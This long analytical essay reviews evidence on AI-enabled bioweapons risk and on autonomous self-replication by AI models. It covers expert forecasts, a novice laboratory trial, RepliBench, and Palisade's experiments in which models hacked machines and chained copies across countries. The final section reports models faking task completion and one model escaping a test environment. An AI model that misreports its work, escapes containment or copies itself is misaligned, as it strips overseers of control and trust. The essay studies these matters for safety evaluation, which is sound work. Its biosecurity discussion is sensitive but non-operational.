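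In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is more than laboratory tips. Skilled people often do not know which of their habits make an experiment work, and others learn those habits by working beside them for a long time. Teams also know things that no single member knows, and this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

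Working with living material is harder still because water, equipment and air differ between laboratories, so people have to adapt even a good protocol to the place where they use it. Experience with one organism is of limited use with another. After somebody has the organism, making a weapon takes several more stages of work, each with its own specialists, and a failure at any stage can ruin the project. Secret groups learn more slowly because they organise themselves to avoid detection.

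On this view, AI supplies more written instructions, but a novice cannot tell which are wrong, and even correct ones must be adapted by someone with experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that experts have announced the end of these barriers with every new technology since the 1980s, from DNA synthesis to gene editing. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* makes the kind of claim she disputes, describing the cost and expertise that a biological weapon requires as "sharply declining for nearly a century".

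The Soviet programme is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence. Scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent full instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it until a team of the original scientists came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years, bringing the total to five. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a second Soviet institute that recruited leading virologists, who also needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to teach them. Veterans of the American programme told her it had taken about two decades to reach the same point.

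These were well-funded states with excellent scientists, and they didn't have to evade law enforcement. If they needed years, a few amateurs with a chatbot look much less threatening.

This evidence applies to some threats better than others. The Soviet Union wanted large quantities of a stable weapon that its armed forces could store and use, and much of the delay at Stepnogorsk came from producing on that scale. A group that wanted to start an epidemic would need far less material, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. The work of the virologists who needed five years is closer to what such a group would do, but they were also learning to make weapons for an army.

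The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a private group that tried to use biological weapons. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s killed nobody. It turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed people by releasing it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Both sides cite the failure of Aum's biological attacks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees it as confirmation that money and degrees are not enough. Mouton and colleagues write that the attacks failed because the cult did not understand the bacterium it was working with, and suggest that AI might close such gaps. In a paper that 1a3orn quotes, the lead scientist's confusion about a basic fact is only "one hypothesised factor". If that was the reason, Aum lacked textbook knowledge rather than tacit knowledge, and a chatbot could have helped, but so could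 a textbook.

Mouton and colleagues counted 36 such attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, or about one in 5,800. The median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews also show that experts can change their judgement of what is possible when they consider the work in detail. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know. By the end he had decided that it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way.

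His second answer deserves more weight than his first because he had thought about it more. But listing every obstacle makes a project look harder, and nobody then asked him to list ways around each one. If he had spent an hour doing that, he might have changed his mind again.

### Poliovirus, horsepox and the skills of beginners

Two scientific results weaken the argument from experience. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's laboratory at Stony Brook University announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without starting from a natural virus. In 2017 it became known that David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta had done the same with horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people. The horsepox genome is nearly thirty times as long as that of poliovirus, but the work took about half a year, compared with about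 three years for poliovirus. A World Health Organization report noted that the horsepox work had not required exceptional skill, money or time.

These demonstrations refute the claim that a virus can come only from another virus. They also show the work becoming faster, as people who warn of falling barriers would predict. But Wimmer and Evans had spent decades studying these families of viruses. Vogel studied how the Stony Brook laboratory worked and found that part of the procedure depended on know-how that even practised staff could not always reproduce. The experiments established what specialists could do, but did not test whether anyone else could do the same.

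Retellings have also exaggerated the horsepox result. Mouton and colleagues, apparently referring to it, write that a university laboratory could resurrect "a dangerous virus similar to smallpox" for as little as $100,000. Horsepox is similar to smallpox, but smallpox is the dangerous virus. The sum is also a marginal cost, so it excludes the building, equipment and years of training that the laboratory already had.

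In October 2026, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made the most direct case against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that many people can acquire simple bench skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. Some 7,500 students a year, many of them still at school, enter a competition to engineer living systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that many protocols tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

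The figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, and growing harmless bacteria is much easier than making a dangerous virus. The figures also raise a problem for the warning, because if hundreds of thousands of people already have the foundational skills and those skills are enough, attacks must be rare for another reason, such as the difficulty of the remaining steps or the lack of motive that Amodei points to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* discusses whom AI tools would help most, and notes that the typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise.

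Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio are partly judging different projects. She is considering a finished weapon that has passed through every stage, while SecureBio is considering the simplest route to serious harm. The main question is whether that route needs only foundational skills, which SecureBio cannot settle in public without describing the route. A controlled trial can help answer part of this question by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI, as researchers have since done.

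### Who gains from a warning

The witnesses may benefit from their own warnings. Katelyn Jetelina asked in Portside whether the warnings of September 2026 were meant to advertise AI's power before a company went public. She said she did not know and that the truth was probably somewhere in the middle. A company that says its product could help make a weapon is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Amodei asked in his testimony for mandatory testing of new models, which a large company can afford more easily than a small rival or a group that gives its models away.

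A company can also have a commercial reason to understate risk, because when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to pay for filters and turn some customers away. The Belfer Center describes company risk frameworks as "vulnerable to competitive pressure". Commercial interest is therefore a reason to be equally suspicious of dramatic general warnings and of a company's decision, just before a launch, that a model is safe enough.

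1a3orn made a similar complaint about charities. Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations in the chain of citations, including SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and 1a3orn suspected it of paying for conclusions. But Open Philanthropy had also funded the Oxford institute where a researcher argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological weapon. Sceptics also have interests. Developers of open models want to keep releasing them, and a scholar who has built a career on the importance of tacit knowledge would not want to find that a chatbot can replace it.

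Funding alone cannot show that a claim is false. A better test, which 1a3orn also proposed, is whether the research could have produced the opposite answer. RAND's experiment meets this test, while the student experiment does not because it had no comparison group. RAND's result also went against a concern that its own chief executive had raised in the Senate a few months before Amodei did.

### Evidence that specialists keep secret

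Specialists in this field also withhold some of what they know. Amodei described Anthropic's findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He added that officials and researchers who had heard more "found our results disquieting". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and the results of safety assessments remains confidential. It also notes that the law or safety rules often prohibit testing.

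Specialists have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since a convincing public proof that a novice could make a weapon would be close to a set of instructions. They also keep quiet about some of the best reasons for reassurance, because a precise account of past failures would help the next group correct them. Readers therefore cannot assume that the hidden evidence is all alarming.

How much a secret finding should count depends on what the company would have said if its tests had gone differently. If Anthropic would have called any result worrying, its warnings are not evidence of danger. But in 2026 it said that its misuse cases did not show an imminent threat and that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold, which suggests that it does not call every result worrying. Its warnings therefore deserve some weight, though less than published data would.

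Secrecy also keeps mistakes from being corrected, because someone who has misread a frightening example and thinks it too dangerous to share will never hear from the person who could explain the error. In biology, there are few people left to ask. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 and the Soviet programme ended in the early 1990s, so no working specialist can say with authority what is feasible, whereas nuclear weapons designers still can.

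Researchers can still publish some kinds of evidence safely. Mouton and colleagues published the scores of their teams' plans but not the plans themselves. The same method can test the experts as well as the models, if the experts record their predictions before they see the results.

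## Two tests of what experts expected of AI in virology

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters for numerical forecasts about AI and laboratory virology. Both sets of forecasts could be checked against results within a year. Most respondents had underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory.

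### A test of troubleshooting

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the earlier survey, which questioned 46 domain experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts were well placed to judge, since 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh.

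The institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* explains that 57 virologists helped develop it, often drawing on practical problems from their own experiments, and that the questions are meant to be hard to answer with a web search.

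Virologists averaged just 22.1% on the test, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties. An answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so guessing rarely works. In April 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. It outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, a comparison The New York Times later quoted. It also matched the best team.

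The median respondent had expected this to happen after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper on the survey. It happened about two months after the survey closed. The institute also asked about other capabilities, which most experts expected between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks AI had probably reached one of these by April 2025, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

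Some of this error came from not knowing what models could already do, rather than from misjudging future progress. Publicly available models had overtaken the typical virologist on the test many months before anybody measured it, so some respondents were predicting for the 2030s something that had nearly happened already.

Respondents may also have misjudged the virologists. The researchers measured the human teams only after the survey, so respondents had to compare AI with an unknown human score. Someone who imagined that a top team would get 80% right would name a much later date than someone who knew that individual experts average 22%. The published medians don't show whether respondents were wrong about AI or about the virologists.

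Later scores on the test are hard to compare with o3's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model released in November, says the full test has 279 questions, not 322. Beam's developers left out the 172 that need images, so its result covers only the other 107.

### Why the risk figures are judgements

The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming that AI matched the top team on the virology test by early 2026. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

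Nobody measured either number, so they don't show that AI has made such an epidemic five times as likely, even though AI did reach that level. There is no long record of human-caused epidemics for calculating a yearly rate, and the outcome in 2028 will hardly help. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% on one estimate and 98.5% on the other. It would take about 190 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by ten to one, though a single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one.

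The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also doesn't isolate the effect of a high test score. If you expect AI to reach some level after 2030 and then learn that it got there in early 2026, you should conclude that AI in general is moving faster than you thought. That is a reason to raise the estimate even if the test has no bearing on epidemics.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but at 1.5% if AI scored well on a written test. The influenza scenario is surely more dangerous. If the same experts answered both questions, at least some of them gave the test score the higher risk, because the median for influenza could not be lower if every expert had rated that scenario at least as risky.

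The institute's next survey, which began after August 2025, is the clearest sign of how loosely people hold these numbers. By then AI had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. Yet the new panel's median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event was now defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The panels were different, and some of the new respondents may not have heard about o3's result. Still, anyone who took the earlier conditional estimate literally would have expected a much higher figure.

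The middle half of the new panel's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk separately and gives figures between 0.15% and 1.0% a year, while stressing how uncertain they are. These figures are not fully independent support, since the paper's author thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run a survey.

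The experts were more hopeful about precautions. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that companies kept the most capable models proprietary and stopped users from getting round the safeguards, and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The lower figure is also a judgement, and nobody has tested these measures against a determined group.

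### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who worked on the virology test, told TIME that the expertise needed to start a pandemic "could become accessible to many, many more people". A high score makes that plausible, but METR (2026) points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025, in the company-backed study that The New York Times mentioned. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet,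 with AI tools blocked.

The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The work imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials and kept the stages separate. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

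The main measure, which Active Site had registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, but excluding them barely changes the comparison.

The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, provided part of the money, and those companies might welcome a reassuring result. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the analysis plan was public before anyone knew who had been in which group. The advisory board included Jens Kuhn and Kathleen Vogel, two of the specialists whose work supports the sceptical side of the argument about bioweapons.

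### What the forecasters had expected

The institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these percentages before the results were released. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the outcome. The last column below is the gap between the two medians, which may not equal the median of the gaps that individual forecasters expected.

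| | Internet only | With AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Every group expected AI to help, and it did not.

With only nine successes in total, chance could have hidden a real benefit. A 95% interval shows how large a benefit is compatible with the counts. The standard error of the difference is √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76), or about 3.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of −1.4 gives an interval from about −8.8 to +6.1 percentage points. That formula is rough when successes are so few, so Hong and colleagues used a better one and got −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points.

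A true benefit of 15 points, the gap between the overall medians, is therefore very implausible, and so is the virologists' figure of 10 points. The superforecasters' figure of 8 points is just outside the interval. Their forecast for the AI group alone looks worse. If each participant with AI had a 16% chance of finishing, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 would finish was only about 0.4%.

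The internet group's counts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%. That range includes the superforecasters' 8% and the overall median of 12%, but not the virologists' 30%.

When expressed as ratios, however, the forecasts are all consistent with the trial. The virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by 1.3, the superforecasters by 2 and the whole panel by a little more than 2, and the trial's interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists' big mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do without AI. They thought that nearly a third would get through the core tasks using only the internet.

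That is an odd mistake for virologists to make, given how often specialists say that beginners underestimate laboratory work. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how much there was to learn. These 17 may also have been unusual. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the difference in the forecasts for the AI group fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.065), and the other comparisons between groups were weaker. They also repeatedly drew random samples from their respondents. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. They call this result robust, though the order was different in up to a quarter of the samples.

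The organisers had also been too optimistic. To decide how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. This gap of almost 22 points was larger than the gap between the two median forecasts from any group of forecasters.

Because so few people finished, the trial had much less statistical power than its organisers had planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. A non-significant result therefore had a 64% probability if AI doubled the odds and about a 95% probability if AI made no difference, which gives a Bayes factor of roughly 0.67 for doubling against no effect. For tripling, the factor is about 0.28. The non-significant result alone should therefore lower confidence in a doubling only a little, and in a tripling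 a good deal more.

### What went better with AI

The table below gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task. It includes the core tasks, which were the main measure, as well as a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids and a final one in measuring a genetic sample.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
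| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring a genetic sample | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The difference for growing cells came closest (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI completed that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). People with AI also finished it about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

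One significant result among so many comparisons is weak evidence, particularly as it leaves out the people who dropped out. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These leads are not independent of each other, because anybody who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. They do suggest that AI helped people get started and get further, even where they did not finish.

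After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend that is not statistically significant. That is a fair reading, since a modest benefit is most likely but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

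Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to believe that it helped them less, while those without it came to believe that it would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used AI more did not have more success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

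Many readers took the result as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps beginners from doing dangerous biology. If that were the whole explanation, people would mostly have known what to do but failed at the manual work, and a better chatbot would make little difference.

In November 2026 researchers at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to check. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), concentrates on the DNA task. Before touching any equipment, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces would fit together and by what method, which is the kind of problem AI ought to be good at.

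The original count made the handwork look like the main obstacle because it included people whose plans could not have worked. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, 56 were counted as asking for the right ones, and only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that they often used them. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

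Of the 77 people in the AI group, 17 never asked for materials, 31 worked from a plan that could not succeed, 17 had a workable plan but failed, and 12 succeeded. More of the failures came from mistaken plans than from poor lab technique, and the models often gave incorrect advice in the chats.

If all 60 people who asked for materials had started from a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That figure is optimistic, because people who noticed that a model's suggestion was wrong may also have been more careful in the lab, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done.

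This weakens the tacit knowledge explanation without removing it. More than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. But most novices, including most of those without AI, managed to grow human cells, which takes sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells look healthy. Specialists often give skills like these as examples of what people can learn only from a teacher. Hong and colleagues write that the high success rate surprised them, although their own planning figures had assumed 53% for the internet group, close to the 55% they found. Their figures were much further off for the DNA task, where they had assumed 58.5% without AI and found 18%.

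Wrong advice also fits one part of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument very well, her point that a novice cannot tell which instructions are wrong. An experienced biologist would have caught many of the models' mistakes. But the need for this kind of expertise, unlike the need for manual skill, protects against misuse only while the models make mistakes that somebody has to catch. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

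SecureBio has a position in this dispute. A week before the reanalysis appeared, Jia and colleagues published SecureBio's case against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, and Nelly Mak is an author of both. The recount does not depend on that position, since it rests on what people wrote in their notebooks at the time. But the forecast that newer models would help novices more goes beyond the evidence. The virology test had already suggested in 2025 that models would give better advice on paper.

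### How one technology produced opposite surprises

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking what the researchers behind any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The virology test measured whether a model's answers were better than a specialist's, while the trial measured whether beginners finished a task.

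A model can beat specialists without being reliable. Although o3 outscored 94% of the virologists and answered 44% of the questions correctly, double the human average of 22%, it still got most of them wrong. Somebody who follows advice step by step needs it to be right nearly every time. Forecasters who assumed that a model that outscored experts would help as much as an expert working beside you would have expected far too much of it in the laboratory.

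The test also leaves less for the model to do, because an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details, described them in the proper terms and often attached an image. A beginner may not notice that anything is wrong, or may leave out a crucial fact. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. AI helps beginners much more when they only have to answer written questions. In a separate experiment, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on tests of this kind as novices with only a search engine, and they outscored specialists on most of the tests that had a specialist score.

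The length of the job also matters, because a benchmark scores each question separately, whereas the trial's main measure counted only people who finished three difficult tasks. AI could therefore give real help with one task and barely change the final count. Suppose it raises the success rate on one of the three by a quarter, as it seems to have done for growing cells, and changes nothing else. The completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person out of 77.

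The two results are compatible. AI answered virology questions better than the experts expected, but it helped beginners less than they expected. AI Frontiers had called the test a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. The trial is evidence against that claim for novices, but it included no trained biologists, who could ask better questions and reject bad answers.

The laboratory result could mislead in either direction. Participants had free materials, a working laboratory and no need to hide, which would make their work easier than a real group's. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

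### After the results

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, since the trial was weak evidence about beginners using 2025 models, and the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks by anyone.

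The 15 people who had forecast the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, started with a lower estimate and also reduced it, from 0.18% to 0.10%. None of the 17 virologists was among them. Success in predicting a trial is one of the few available checks on someone's ability to judge the risk of an epidemic, though it does not prove that ability.

The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with only 5% of those without. They did not expect such a result soon, as their median forecast for the share of the AI group finishing those tasks was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

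Those forecasts stay very close to the 5.2% of 2025. The forecasters made them before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with a wrong plan, and the models have improved a great deal since. If better advice is enough to get many more beginners through the DNA task, 7% may be too low, and the experts, who had earlier expected too much of AI in the laboratory, will have underestimated it.

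Hands-on trials are still rare, and Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones as either very short or limited to ten people or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common bacteria produce a protein, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The paper warns that studies like this can take months to plan and run. By the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, the models it had tested were already out of date. GovAI's article recommends a new trial about every six months, and says that the main obstacle is finding people who can run one, not the cost.

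## Autonomous replication

An AI system replicates autonomously if it copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. People who worry about losing control of AI see this as a turning point, because nobody could then stop the system by switching off a single machine. Researchers can test this ability more directly than they can test a model's ability to help with biological weapons. They put a model on isolated computers, tell it to spread, and count the working copies.

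Since 2023, several groups have tested whether AI systems can replicate autonomously. After almost every result, some people said that AI had passed a threshold and others disagreed. In most of the experiments, researchers supplied part of what an AI system would need to replicate and tested only whether it could manage the rest, so it helps to know which parts they supplied.

### The four parts

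In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a benchmark that divides autonomous replication into four abilities. An AI system has to obtain money or computing power, get hold of its own weights (the files of learned numbers that make up the model), install a working copy on another machine, and keep that copy running and out of human control for long periods.

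A model must complete all four parts to replicate. If it managed each part 80% of the time, with independent failures, it would complete all four only 41% of the time. AISI therefore treats the benchmark as better evidence that a model cannot replicate than that it can. A model that cannot do the separate tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

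The difficulty of each part depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so the second part takes almost no effort for one. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so those models would have to steal the weights.

### First tests and a "red line"

Models mostly failed the earliest tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group now called METR tested an early version and found it ineffective at replicating on its own. Later that year, METR built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks that involved getting resources, making copies and coping with new obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. METR concluded that these agents could not replicate on their own, but warned that its tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would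 be able to.

METR's conclusion was only about the agents it tested. Later experiments used better models, so their results do not contradict it. The warning has also held up well, though it was too vague to score.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already passed the "red line" of self-replication. International statements use "red line" for something AI must never do. The researchers had tested two open models with about 70 billion parameters (learned numbers) each. Meta's model made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten. The team contrasted these results with the ratings by OpenAI and Google, which had both classed their own leading models as low risk for self-replication.

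Critics objected that the task was easy. The models already had access to their own weights and to a computer that could run the copy, so the experiment tested only whether they could get a copy running. The team also reported that models could copy themselves to survive a shutdown, but nobody was trying to find and remove the copies.

The objection is correct, and it explains how the companies' ratings and the Fudan result can both be right. The ratings summarised wider sets of tasks, most of which the Fudan models did not attempt. The experiment did refute any belief that 2024 models could not install a copy of themselves. It also showed a weakness of overall ratings, since a model can get a low one even if it has mastered one of the four parts.

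### What AISI found in 2025

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested all four parts, but separately. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The scoring was generous, because it counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a task by that standard about half the time.

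The models could rent computers and handle cryptocurrency. They struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks, extract model weights protected by realistic defences, and set up copies that would last. Some failures may understate the models' ability. AISI saw some models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, and others refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation.

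Black and colleagues judged that the models of early 2025 did not pose "a credible threat of self-replication", but that the ability could soon emerge. They also listed the obstacles that remained, so readers can check which ones later models overcame.

### From 6% to 81%

Palisade Research, whose May 2026 experiment came up earlier as an example of a demonstration, added a step that the Fudan team had left out. Its models had to break into the other computer before they could install anything there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, give these results for the models that companies keep on their own servers:

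| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The samples are small, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. The 95% interval is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs and so produced a working copy in only 15% of the 82.

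None of the models in the table copied itself. They had no access to their own weights, so Palisade gave them the weights of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, to install. The 81% therefore measures how often Claude could break into a computer and set up Qwen on it. The models that did copy themselves were versions of Qwen. The best of them, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), and one with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 9 of 47 (19%).

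Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but usually failed to transfer the weights or get the copy working. The later Claude models improved at those stages, which belong to the third of AISI's four parts. The deliberate vulnerability of the targets therefore does not explain the rise from 6% to 81%.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had spread from there through the United States and Finland to India, each copy breaking into the next machine. The researchers then stopped it.

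One such chain does not show that a population of copies would grow, because growth requires each copy to make more than one working copy, on average, before somebody removes it. In more controlled tests with the larger Qwen, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. A copy needs about 17 attempts on average to replace itself at a 6% success rate, and three at 33%. How many attempts it would get depends on how long it can keep running, which is the fourth item on AISI's list and the one Palisade hardly tested.

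Air and colleagues list substantial limitations. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally install. The researchers told the model which machine to attack. The target also needed expensive graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and few computers on the internet have suitable ones. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

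One obstacle AISI found in 2025 was that identity checks stopped models from getting money to rent computers. No model overcame this obstacle, but it disappeared because a model that takes over somebody else's computer does not need to rent one. Rutherford's doubts about proton beams likewise applied to only one method.

### "Not currently feasible"

The specialists Live Science asked about the Palisade result mostly accepted it but disputed its importance. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, have existed for decades. Jeff Watkins, the consultant whose remark about Mythos came up earlier, saw a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks, but he also said that self-replication was no longer purely theoretical.

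He said that replication by something as powerful as Mythos was "not currently feasible" because of the resources it would take, and rough arithmetic supports him. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and it ran on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. If Mythos is that large and needs as much storage per parameter as Qwen, its weights take up nearly 5,000 gigabytes, and it would need more than 60 such GPUs just to hold them. A network's owners would probably notice both the transfer and the machines the model kept busy.

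Nothing that Anthropic or the academic researchers who built AI worms published later in 2026 contradicts Watkins, because they worked with much smaller models. Air and colleagues mention that Mythos escaped from a test environment by finding real security flaws. This is evidence about its ability to break in and out of computers, but the escape did not involve copying weights.

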